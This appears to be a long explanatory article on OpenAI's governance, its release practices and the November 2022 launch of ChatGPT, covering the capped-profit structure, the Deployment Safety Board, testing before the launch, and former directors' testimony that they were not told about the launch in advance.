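# Commercial pressure and safety review at OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT

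## How OpenAI was governed and how it released models before ChatGPT

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text, free to anyone on the web. OpenAI called it a "research preview", meaning a public trial of an unfinished product to gather feedback. More than a million people tried it within five days, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). Over the following year OpenAI took a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, released a stronger model called GPT-4 and built a range of paid products. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Former insiders have argued ever since, some of them under oath, about how much safety review influenced what OpenAI released and when. Much of that argument concerns arrangements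 that predate ChatGPT.

### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Altman, Elon Musk and the other founders worried that Google, which had bought the London company DeepMind, would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and keep it to itself. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders promised to publish their research and give away their code. Donors pledged $1 billion, though Kahn reports from tax records that only a fraction of it arrived. Meanwhile, training large neural networks was costing tens of millions of dollars. Researchers were also expensive, and Ilya Sutskever, the lead scientist, earned $1.9 million a year.

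In March 2019 OpenAI set up what it called a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, which OpenAI agreed with each investor in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the ceiling was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The first board had three employees (Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman) and five outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and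 Tasha McCauley).

The capped-profit plan caused a row. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) is a reaction written the day after the announcement, which Irpan mostly kept to himself for fifteen months because so many people were yelling. One complaint was about the size of the cap. TechCrunch calculated that a $10 million investment would reach it only after returning $1 billion, which made the limit look rather nominal. OpenAI answered in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a cap removes the incentive to chase value without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

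Both sides were arguing about a future in which OpenAI was very rich, but in 2022 the company was losing money. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million for that year. A ceiling on returns does not relieve the pressure to find someone to pay the next computing bill and to have something to show them.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Fortune (2019) pointed out that part of the money could return to Microsoft as purchases of computing on Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft invested again in 2021, according to OpenAI (2023), which also announced a third and much larger investment. Kahn reported that Microsoft had invested $2 billion before that third investment, which neither company had disclosed. This was almost certainly the 2021 investment, since his total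 of $13 billion consists of $1 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion.

What did Microsoft get? It became the preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI developed short of AGI. OpenAI's board kept the right to decide when AGI had arrived, which would effectively have ended the partnership, as the Associated Press (2025) explained when the two companies renegotiated the point. (OpenAI replaced the whole capped-profit arrangement in October 2025 with a public benefit corporation that has ordinary shares and that the nonprofit still controls, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out.)

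The deal also changed OpenAI's purpose fairly quickly. In March 2019 the company had described itself as "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". In July Brockman wrote that a product would be the obvious way to cover costs but would change the company's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead. He told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular system. Four years later, Sutskever conceded to Kahn that the relationship with Microsoft had created an "expectation that we do need to make some kind of a useful product", but insisted that the core of the culture hadn't changed. Some former employees disagreed, telling Kahn that pressure to concentrate on language models grew substantially after Microsoft's first investment, partly because those models could be sold right away.

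### The charter's warning about a race

OpenAI wrote its charter before it created the company, and the company's paperwork gave the charter precedence. In the charter, OpenAI said it was worried about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

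That promise is unusual for a technology company, but it is also narrow. It covers only the last stretch before AGI, and OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and whether AGI was close enough for the promise to apply. The clause doesn't cover what OpenAI should do when a rival is about to launch a better chatbot. In the charter, OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. That goal conflicts with avoiding a race, even well before AGI. OpenAI later used the term "acceleration risk" for part of this problem, the danger that a release speeds up competition between developers and lowers safety standards.

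The return cap, the AGI exception in Microsoft's licence and the promise to stop and assist share a weakness, because they were designed for a late stage of OpenAI's development. For an ordinary product launch in 2022 or 2023, the safeguards were the board's general power over the company and whatever review process the staff had built. Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* says the wide discretion of such boards can counter the pressure for profit, but doubts that it did so at OpenAI, given how Altman's dismissal ended.

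### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI changed how it released language models twice before ChatGPT. It released GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, in stages. It announced the model in February 2019 and published a small version, then released larger ones over the following months, with the largest in November. OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as its reason, and the delay gave outsiders time to study a weaker model before a stronger one was released. But OpenAI couldn't reverse any of these releases, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

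When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers. Customers used it through an API (application programming interface), which let their software send text to those computers and receive the model's reply. OpenAI reviewed applications for access and could charge for use. It could also watch for abuse and cut off offenders, which would not have been possible if the model had run on other people's machines.

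This led to iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive systems to the public to learn about their risks from real use. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made the case for it to Kahn in early 2023, saying, "You cannot build AGI by just staying in the lab." She said the company couldn't predict how people would use or misuse a model until they had it. OpenAI did not know that writing software would be one of GPT-3's most popular uses until it saw people doing it. It had most feared political disinformation, but the most common malicious use was advertising spam. Murati also argued that society would cope better with the shock of powerful AI if people had seen milder versions first.

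This argument has some merit, and the programming example supports it well. The disinformation example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could count only the abuse it detected. Spam is high-volume and easy to spot, but a competent propagandist's requests would look much like anyone else's writing. The most frequent misuse also may not be the most harmful. Kahn reports a blunter reply from critics, that releasing advanced AI to find out what it does is like handing people loaded guns to see whether they will shoot one another.

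Under iterative deployment, safety and business reasons support the same decisions. Releasing a model early teaches OpenAI about risk and also brings in customers, feedback and investors. Keeping it behind an API limits misuse while protecting intellectual property and revenue. In January 2023, OpenAI combined the two aims when it described learning from real-world use as critical to building systems that are "safe and useful". If both reasons support every decision, an outsider can't tell which one the company acted on. One former employee told Kahn that safety talk "often seemed like just a fig leaf for business concerns".

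Separating the motives would take a case where they conflict, such as a company holding back a product while a rival releases one. That same former employee described such a case. OpenAI had limited access to DALL-E 2, its image generator, for fear of misuse, and, according to the former employee, dropped the limit as soon as Midjourney and Stability AI released rival products. OpenAI says it widened access only after careful testing had given it confidence in its safety systems. The timing fits either account. The former employee is anonymous, and OpenAI's reply contains no test results. Still, some former employees said this general drift was among the reasons a dozen staff, many of whom worked on safety, left in 2021 and founded a competing lab, Anthropic.

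### What "safety" refers to

Sutskever denied that OpenAI had downgraded safety. He told Kahn that safety had been "localized to one team" before the Anthropic departures and was now every team's responsibility. This claim is hard to assess because reports about OpenAI use "safety" to mean at least three different things.

Alignment research tries to make a model do what its designers and users intend, including, eventually, models smarter than the people checking them. Policy and risk assessment involves estimating what a model could do in the world and judging on what terms to release it. Trust and safety staff write the usage rules, detect abuse and act against users who break the rules. Hiring alignment researchers therefore doesn't give a company the staff to handle abuse reports. When OpenAI described its roughly 100 employees in March 2019, it sorted them into capabilities, safety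 (by which it meant alignment) and policy. It didn't list trust and safety, which is unsurprising given that it said it was not making products.

Accounts of the releases repeatedly mention three practices. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly. If raters reward helpfulness and mark down abuse or dangerous advice, the same training makes the model both more useful and less harmful. Combining the two aims is convenient for the company, but it makes it hard to work out later how much of the effort went into safety.

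Red teaming means having people deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully, to find faults before release. Microsoft (2023), describing its own practice to the UK government, noted that testers have to repeat their attempts because a prompt that causes no trouble once may do so the next time. It tests both the model alone and the finished application, because some failures persist despite the safeguards engineers add in between. Red teaming is a way to assess risk, and it does not ensure that anyone fixes the faults it finds or delays the launch until they are fixed.

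A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, the tests run on it and the safeguards the developer added. OpenAI produced one for GPT-4. System cards are often the best evidence available, but the developer writes them and also wants to sell the model.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had a formal review process that it shared with Microsoft. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is a joint body for reviewing powerful models before release, and is separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

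In its 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments". Microsoft and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means putting the model into another product. The review included an attempt to discover the model's capabilities. Staff prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran its own review of the model as it would appear in a Microsoft product. It said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the DSB's process.

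The review process had a trigger and paperwork, but Microsoft's description leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. It doesn't give the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether, for example, a new chat interface on a slightly improved model would have needed a review. It also doesn't name the DSB's members, give a voting rule, or explain whether the DSB could stop or postpone a release or only give advice that executives were free to ignore. It also matters that Microsoft wrote the description two years after the DSB began, for a government audience, while arguing that it was already behaving responsibly.

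Later accounts suggest that people inside OpenAI treated the DSB's approval as required. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a second-hand summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the joint committee approving individual GPT-4 features. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's sworn testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Such clearance would have been unnecessary if the review were optional. If her account is right, the rule could still fail because it depended on executives telling one another the truth about when it applied.

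No regulator was in place to catch such a failure if the DSB did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* described the leading labs as mostly free to decide for themselves whether a system was safe enough to release.

### Three questions about any release

People on both sides of the argument about OpenAI's safety reviews tend to treat an answer to one question as an answer to all three: whether a review took place before a release, whether it changed the release date, and whether it changed the product.

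A review can take place without changing the product, and it can change the product without delaying the release, for example if engineers add a filter while the marketing team is still writing the announcement. The best evidence that a review changed the product is a difference between the version that reviewers saw and the version that shipped, together with some sign that the reviewers caused it. RLHF makes the cause harder to identify, because the politer, more careful model it produces is also one that more people will pay for.

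A trained model can go unreleased for months for many reasons, so the gap between the end of training and release shouldn't automatically be counted as a safety delay. This will matter a good deal for GPT-4. ChatGPT itself went unreleased for a while in 2022, and the reasons Brockman gave Kahn had nothing to do with danger. Early testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked suitable data, among other problems, and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort.

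Safety testing may take up part of the gap between the end of training and launch without delaying the launch, since engineers may be using the same weeks to make the model cheaper to run or to build the product around it. The length of the gap is therefore an upper limit on any delay that a review after training could have caused. To show that a review did delay a launch, we would need evidence that the company meant to launch on an earlier date and that a reviewer's objection made it wait.

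## The decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it already had a better model. GPT-4 had finished training in about August, as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled four years later in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. ChatGPT ran on a model from the older GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI chose to release this weaker model first and gave its staff about two weeks to get it ready. The people involved have often discussed that choice, nearly always in hindsight, and they mostly agree about the dates but differ about the reasons.

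### From a shelved project to a launch date

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project that could search the internet and write answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). The team liked its conversational interface and attached a similar one to GPT-3.5. According to Kahn, the original purpose was research, because dialogue produces constant human feedback, which OpenAI wanted for training its language models to do what users asked. OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's 2022 Build developer conference and got almost no reaction.

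By the autumn, Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot to concentrate on the specialised ones, Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Brockman told the magazine, "None of us were that enamored by it." OpenAI changed its mind in November. According to Forbes, it did so because the specialised chatbots hadn't caught on inside the company and because tools like Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, had set off a boom in AI products.

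Some weeks before the launch, the executive team spent an entire meeting on whether to release the chatbot, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told CNBC in an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. Lightcap took the length of the discussion as a sign that it mattered, because Altman usually moves between topics quickly. The doubts he remembered were practical. OpenAI had a limited supply of GPUs, the chips that run its models, and saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Some executives weren't sure a public chatbot was worth the time. Altman favoured "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about typing to a model. The summary mentions no safety objections, but it covers only what Lightcap chose to tell a business channel a year later.

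The researchers building ChatGPT disagreed among themselves about whether to wait. Two of them, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, told The Verge that some colleagues wanted something more polished because they had watched other companies release half-finished bots that failed. Waiting for GPT-4 was also appealing. In mid-November, Meta had taken Galactica, its language model for science, offline after it generated false research, so some of the debate probably took place within days of the decision.

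Fedus and Kim say that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, had the deciding vote. He and Altman both wanted to get the technology into people's hands quickly. With two weeks of November left, Schulman settled on November 30 for the release, which puts the decision at around November 16. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), relaying a New York Times report, says that Altman approved the launch, also about two weeks beforehand. Both accounts can be true if Schulman pushed for the date and Altman approved it.

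The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and started a two-week sprint. Much of the system already existed, including a visual interface that OpenAI reused from a demonstration it had given Bill Gates earlier in the year. But nobody had yet tested the system for security vulnerabilities, according to Kim, so the team spent much of the sprint on red teaming. OpenAI also shortened the working title, "Chat with GPT-3.5", to ChatGPT.

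On 29 November Brockman told staff that he expected "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". The next day OpenAI published a blog post, and Altman announced the chatbot on Twitter as an early demo and "very much a research release".

### Why OpenAI did not wait for GPT-4

A good explanation has to account for two separate things, the decision to release an older model and the hurry to release it.

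In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing ChatGPT to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. It particularly asked for reports of harmful outputs that could come up in ordinary use, without deliberate provocation, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who built it. One of them, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that staff had seen the release as a research preview, which Heaven took to mean partly a way to fix flaws with the public's help. Nick Turley, who became ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that he had planned to release it, go home for the holiday and come back to see what people wanted. OpenAI's behaviour fits these accounts, since within weeks the team was shipping updates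 that addressed users' complaints, such as long-winded answers.

OpenAI did want feedback, which explains why it sought a public release when it already had a private test. But that doesn't explain the two-week deadline, because OpenAI would have learned much the same things from a launch in January.

Brockman gives a different reason. He told Stratechery that GPT-4 was the model he expected to change the world, and that he saw ChatGPT as a way to get the infrastructure "battle-tested" before GPT-4 arrived. This would explain the choice of GPT-3.5, since any outages would affect a model that mattered less to the company. He was speaking nearly four years later, and his account makes the launch look more planned than the "Hail Mary" that Kahn, citing Brockman, reported in January 2023. Still, OpenAI's launch post offers some support. It ended by saying the company was excited to carry the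 lessons into "the deployment of more capable systems", and OpenAI's staff knew, as most readers did not, that one such system had already finished training. The need to test the infrastructure before GPT-4 gave OpenAI a reason to launch within a few months, but not a reason for anyone to work through Thanksgiving.

Competition would explain the hurry better. According to The Verge, The New York Times reported that some team members worried that competitors would release a new wave of chatbots before OpenAI did. They had reason to worry, because DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that had also learned from human feedback and could look up current information online, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time of the launch. Retellings of the decision often name Anthropic as the rival and describe a rumour inside OpenAI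 that it was about to release a chatbot. None of the builders who spoke to Heaven or The Verge mentioned that rumour in the published interviews, and Brockman didn't mention it when he described the launch to Stratechery, so nobody who has spoken on the record about the decision has confirmed it.

An email from Altman is firmer evidence that he was thinking about release dates in this way. On 1 October 2022 he wrote to OpenAI's board about a plan to release a small language model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", and thought it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email became public in Musk v. Altman, and Willison reproduced the passage in July 2026. It shows that, about six weeks before the final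 decision on ChatGPT, Altman considered getting ahead of a rival a good reason to release a model early. Because it concerns a different product, it can't show why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did.

Kahn also raised the possibility that the launch was connected to the large funding round OpenAI was then in the middle of. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence, and nobody has produced evidence that it wasn't. The low forecasts inside the company count somewhat against the idea, because the president expected the launch to earn one popular tweet thread, which would have done little to attract investors.

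On balance, the desire for feedback and a rehearsal for GPT-4 are good explanations for releasing GPT-3.5 as a chatbot. Fear of a rival is the best available explanation for the speed of the release, though the evidence for that motive is the most indirect. Another possible explanation is that the project had drifted for most of a year and Schulman gave it a deadline. He and Altman may also have believed what Fedus and Kim say they argued, that people should get to use the chatbot.

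### What OpenAI tested

Heaven asked how OpenAI had made sure that ChatGPT was ready, and concluded that the team had done nothing different from its earlier releases because it thought its usual bar was high enough. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, did describe some additional red teaming. "Everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model," he told Heaven, and outside groups did the same. OpenAI also gave trusted users early access. The Verge's account, from 21 months later, makes it sound as if red teaming was the team's main work in the final two weeks. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference affects how strongly the testing supports the claim that ChatGPT was ready. Neither account says how many outsiders took part, how long they had, or what result would have made OpenAI postpone the launch.

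The trials with ordinary users mainly tested whether people liked the product. OpenAI gave the prototype to about 50 friends and relatives of the team, and Turley emailed each of them every day. Fedus recalls that about a tenth of them, or around five people, used it daily. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman remembers about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay to use it. These may have been two separate groups, or Fedus and Brockman may remember the same programme differently. Either way, the sample was small, and friends, relatives and paid testers were unlikely to include many people who wanted to write malware.

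The team also evaluated ChatGPT against language models that were already available, including InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in much the same way. Schulman told Heaven that the biggest worry was factuality, because the model tended to make things up. He said that if ChatGPT was better than the available models on factuality and other safety issues, it "should be good to go". He said it did seem "a bit more factual and safe", according to "our limited evaluations".

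OpenAI's launch post gave one example, a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer accepts the premise and says he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's answer notes that Columbus died in 1506. This is a real improvement, but OpenAI picked the example. The post contains no scores from the evaluations and no account of the red teaming.

Schulman's test was relative, so every release that passes becomes part of the standard for the next one, and nobody has to decide how much fabrication or abuse is acceptable in absolute terms. The test does encourage improvement, because each model has to beat its predecessors. But it covers only the qualities OpenAI measured, and OpenAI measured the model's answers, not whether the audience for them was about to change.

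Agarwal said the team applied the same standard to the red teaming. Testers found that ChatGPT produced some unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced all of them too. She said, "So in terms of risk, as a research preview, it felt fine."

### Whether GPT-3.5's availability made ChatGPT safe

The builders' case for launching therefore depended on a similar model already being available. Leike said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Schulman said the raw technical capabilities of ChatGPT and the earlier models didn't differ substantially on standard benchmarks. Agarwal said the team hadn't thought of ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 had been "out there in the world" and was known to be safe enough.

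The earlier availability of GPT-3.5 is a decent argument for releasing ChatGPT, but it applies only to determined misusers. Anyone who wanted GPT-3.5 to write spam could already pay to use it, so withholding ChatGPT would have denied them very little. ChatGPT was in some ways harder to misuse, because it had been trained to refuse many requests. OpenAI had also added its Moderation API, a separate filter that warned about or blocked some unsafe content, though the company expected it to miss some. Agarwal later conceded that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got round the refusals.

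Even for spammers, though, the two products differed, because the API charged for use and ChatGPT was free to anyone with an OpenAI account. According to Kahn, Altman put the computing cost of a chat at "single-digit cents", which OpenAI now paid.

The argument is much weaker for everyone else. Heaven noted that OpenAI had never pitched the earlier models to the general public. Most people could only encounter GPT-3.5 inside an application whose developer had chosen its purpose and could check its output. ChatGPT let them use the model directly. Kahn reports that in its first 24 hours a dermatologist was asking it medical questions and many students were using it to do their homework. A wrong answer that a programmer would have caught while testing an app now went straight to someone who had asked because they didn't know the answer.

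The chat format also changes how people use a model. Schulman praised it for letting users get to what they wanted "by going back and forth", but it equally lets users who have been refused try another wording. Fluent conversation may also make mistakes more convincing. The first limitation OpenAI listed in its launch post was that ChatGPT gives answers that sound plausible but are wrong.

ChatGPT's builders made most of this argument themselves when they said that it was no more capable than earlier models and took off because it was accessible and easy to talk to. If accessibility can turn an obscure model into a mass product, it can also change the risks, and a year of experience with developers is weak evidence of what the public will do. Agarwal made a similar point about putting a chatbot into a search engine in March 2023, when she told Heaven that what matters with these models is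 the context in which people use them. The same reasoning applies to the move from an API to a free website.

The total harm from a chatbot depends on how often its answers go wrong, how bad the results are, how many people use it, and how much they use it. Comparing ChatGPT's outputs with GPT-3.5's covers only the first two. If the number of users grows a hundredfold and people use the chatbot in the same way, it does fifty times as much harm even if its answers go wrong half as often.

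OpenAI's staff did not expect that sort of growth. According to The Verge, most guesses in an internal Slack poll fell between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (passage reproduced in Willison, 2023). That detail came from one employee, and it seems to conflict with the guess of a million unless the poll and the betting pool were separate. A million people tried ChatGPT in its first five days, ten times the highest bet and at least twenty times what most people in the poll had guessed.

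The team's judgement that the risk "felt fine" applied to a small research preview, and it relied on an unstated forecast that few people would use ChatGPT. It would be unfair to blame the team for failing to predict one of the fastest product launches in history, especially after a year in which hardly anyone had wanted the product, but OpenAI could have limited the number of accounts at the start. Once the forecast proved wrong, the company could undo the launch only by shutting down the most talked-about product in the industry. Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity had made many problems that the team already knew about "become critical", and the staff who dealt with abuse felt the strain almost at once.

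### What the safety staff knew

Hao and Warzel also reported that the launch was so low-key that many employees who weren't directly involved, "including those in safety functions", didn't realise it had happened. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. Their account is hard to reconcile with Leike's claim that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model. He was probably exaggerating a little, though it's also possible that people tested the chatbot without knowing that the public would get it within days.

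Two of OpenAI's safety staff, Leike and Agarwal, worked on the release, and the launch post credits them in a list of nearly 90 names. OpenAI had around 300 employees, so many others, including some who worked on safety, could easily have had no part in it. The report suggests that the launch didn't depend on the safety teams as a whole. If the company had needed sign-off from each safety function, each would have known the date, and anyone who didn't know about the release couldn't have objected to it.

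OpenAI tested ChatGPT for safety before releasing it, but there's no public evidence of a review that could have stopped or postponed the launch. In the published accounts, nobody who described the preparations to Heaven or The Verge mentioned the Deployment Safety Board. A chat version of an existing model may have fallen below the board's thresholds, which would fit the builders' view that it posed no new risk.

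The testing didn't move the date. Schulman chose 30 November before the final round of red teaming, and OpenAI launched on 30 November.

It is less clear whether safety work changed the product. The RLHF training made ChatGPT refuse more and, on OpenAI's limited evidence, fabricate less, and the Moderation API caught some of the remaining problems. OpenAI had developed the methods and tools behind those safeguards for earlier models. The team's only documented response to the problems that red teaming found during the sprint was to compare them with GPT-3.5's faults and accept them. Leike and Agarwal both said that they had known before the launch about jailbreaking, the use of cleverly worded prompts to get round a model's refusals. The engineers may well have made small fixes in those two weeks, but no participant has publicly described one.

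The nonprofit's directors had the authority to stop the launch, but former director Helen Toner testified in Musk v. Altman that they learned of it from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*).

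## What the board was told about ChatGPT and the first GPT-4 features

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until late 2023. In May 2024 she told the podcast The TED AI Show that nobody had informed the board about ChatGPT in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. Her complaint about the launch is that Altman withheld information, not that he lied. She also accused him of giving directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. One reported example of this dates from the winter of ChatGPT's launch.

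### Who knew about the launch

In Toner's complaint, "the board" means the outside directors, whose job was to supervise the people running the company. It can't mean every director, because Altman and Brockman were directors and both knew about the launch. Sutskever was also a director. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12* (2025), puts the board at nine members before three of Altman's allies left.

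Toner repeated her account in the video deposition that jurors in Musk v. Altman watched on 6 May 2026. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Toner wasn't surprised to learn of the launch from screenshots. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she testified. She had come to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* (2026) reports that she also said the board often learned of big OpenAI news from Twitter and not from Altman. By her account, the launch was part of a pattern, though the directors had known for some time that news wasn't reaching them.

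Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The newspaper linked this concern to turmoil during preparations for the release, but directors who found out from Twitter couldn't have objected beforehand, so she was probably describing their reaction afterwards. Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink, is the mother of four of his children, and was a co-plaintiff in the lawsuit until she dropped out before the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Still, her account of the lack of notice matches Toner's.

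Tasha McCauley, who had been a director since 2018, supported the general pattern in her deposition, though she didn't discuss the ChatGPT launch in the parts that Piedmont Exedra reported. She said she had joined the board cautiously optimistic about a structure built to resist investor pressure, but that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By the end, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

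### What the replies dispute

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board after Altman's return in November 2023, with Taylor as chair. Taylor told the podcast he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". Two days after the episode came out, he and Summers published a longer answer in The Economist, which Business Insider covered in *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They were responding to an article in the same magazine by Toner and McCauley, who had argued that self-governance at AI companies can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

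Taylor and Summers wrote that they did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI. They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that it ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months.

Both statements are true and explain why an executive might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, but neither is a denial or evidence that Altman mentioned it. If he had told the outside directors, an email or a set of minutes could have settled the matter. Taylor and Summers had good reason to produce such a record, since they were citing the law firm WilmerHale's review of more than 30,000 documents, but they offered the research-project explanation instead.

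The rest of their answer concerned other questions. They said the review had found that the old board didn't dismiss Altman over product safety, but that finding concerns the directors' motives a year after the launch. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Toner had herself rejected the theory that a technological advance had frightened them. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. He may well have been, but those six months began after his employer had fired him for a lack of candour, and he could be expected to take more care with the new board than with the old one.

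At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo said that people who had done business with Altman had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. These answers defend his character but give little evidence of what he told directors in November 2022.

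It seems fairly well established that the board was not told about the launch of ChatGPT beforehand. Two former directors have testified to this, and the chair who replaced them argued that the launch was minor but did not claim that anyone had announced it to the board. Whether Altman did anything wrong is harder to settle, because it depends on what he was obliged to tell the board.

### What oversight would have required

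In their reported testimony, none of the former directors pointed to a written rule requiring management to notify the board before a launch. The board had only its general power over the company.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about the customary role of a nonprofit's board. He said the board doesn't manage the organisation but oversees the people who do, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among its most important duties. Molo asked him about complaints that OpenAI had launched products without the board's knowledge. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer said, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and Molo had asked him to assume that the facts were as Musk alleged. His general point is hard to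 argue with, because a board can't evaluate a chief executive if it doesn't know what he is doing. But the point doesn't determine which launches are important enough to report.

Whether to tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT was a borderline call, given what OpenAI knew at the time. Staff expected a small trial, and directors would soon start ignoring updates if the chief executive told them about every small trial. But the launch had taken up a whole executive meeting, so it probably deserved two lines in an email to the directors.

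The email might have made little difference. The outside directors worked part-time and, by most accounts, received little or no pay and held no equity. They couldn't have tested the model themselves in two weeks, and testing might not have told them much. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. She described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the directors had asked how many people would use ChatGPT, they would have heard the same low forecasts as everyone else.

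The directors could still have asked whether the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the release, and whether OpenAI would limit the number of accounts if the forecasts were wrong. Neither question required technical skill. But the directors would probably have supported the release anyway, and ChatGPT would still have come out on 30 November.

Nathan Labenz's account of testing GPT-4 suggests that OpenAI's directors had little first-hand knowledge of the model. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), he describes getting early access as a customer in August 2022 and then joining the red team. He asked OpenAI staff whether the company had set any conditions for releasing the model, and they wouldn't tell him. Friends in AI safety research suggested that he approach the board. The director he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but she had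 never used it. Labenz had been using it for more than two months by then. She was confident that she could get access if she wanted it.

OpenAI then removed him from the red team for talking to people outside the company. When the director looked into his concerns, OpenAI's staff told her he couldn't be trusted. She wrote back to thank him and said she would handle the matter internally.

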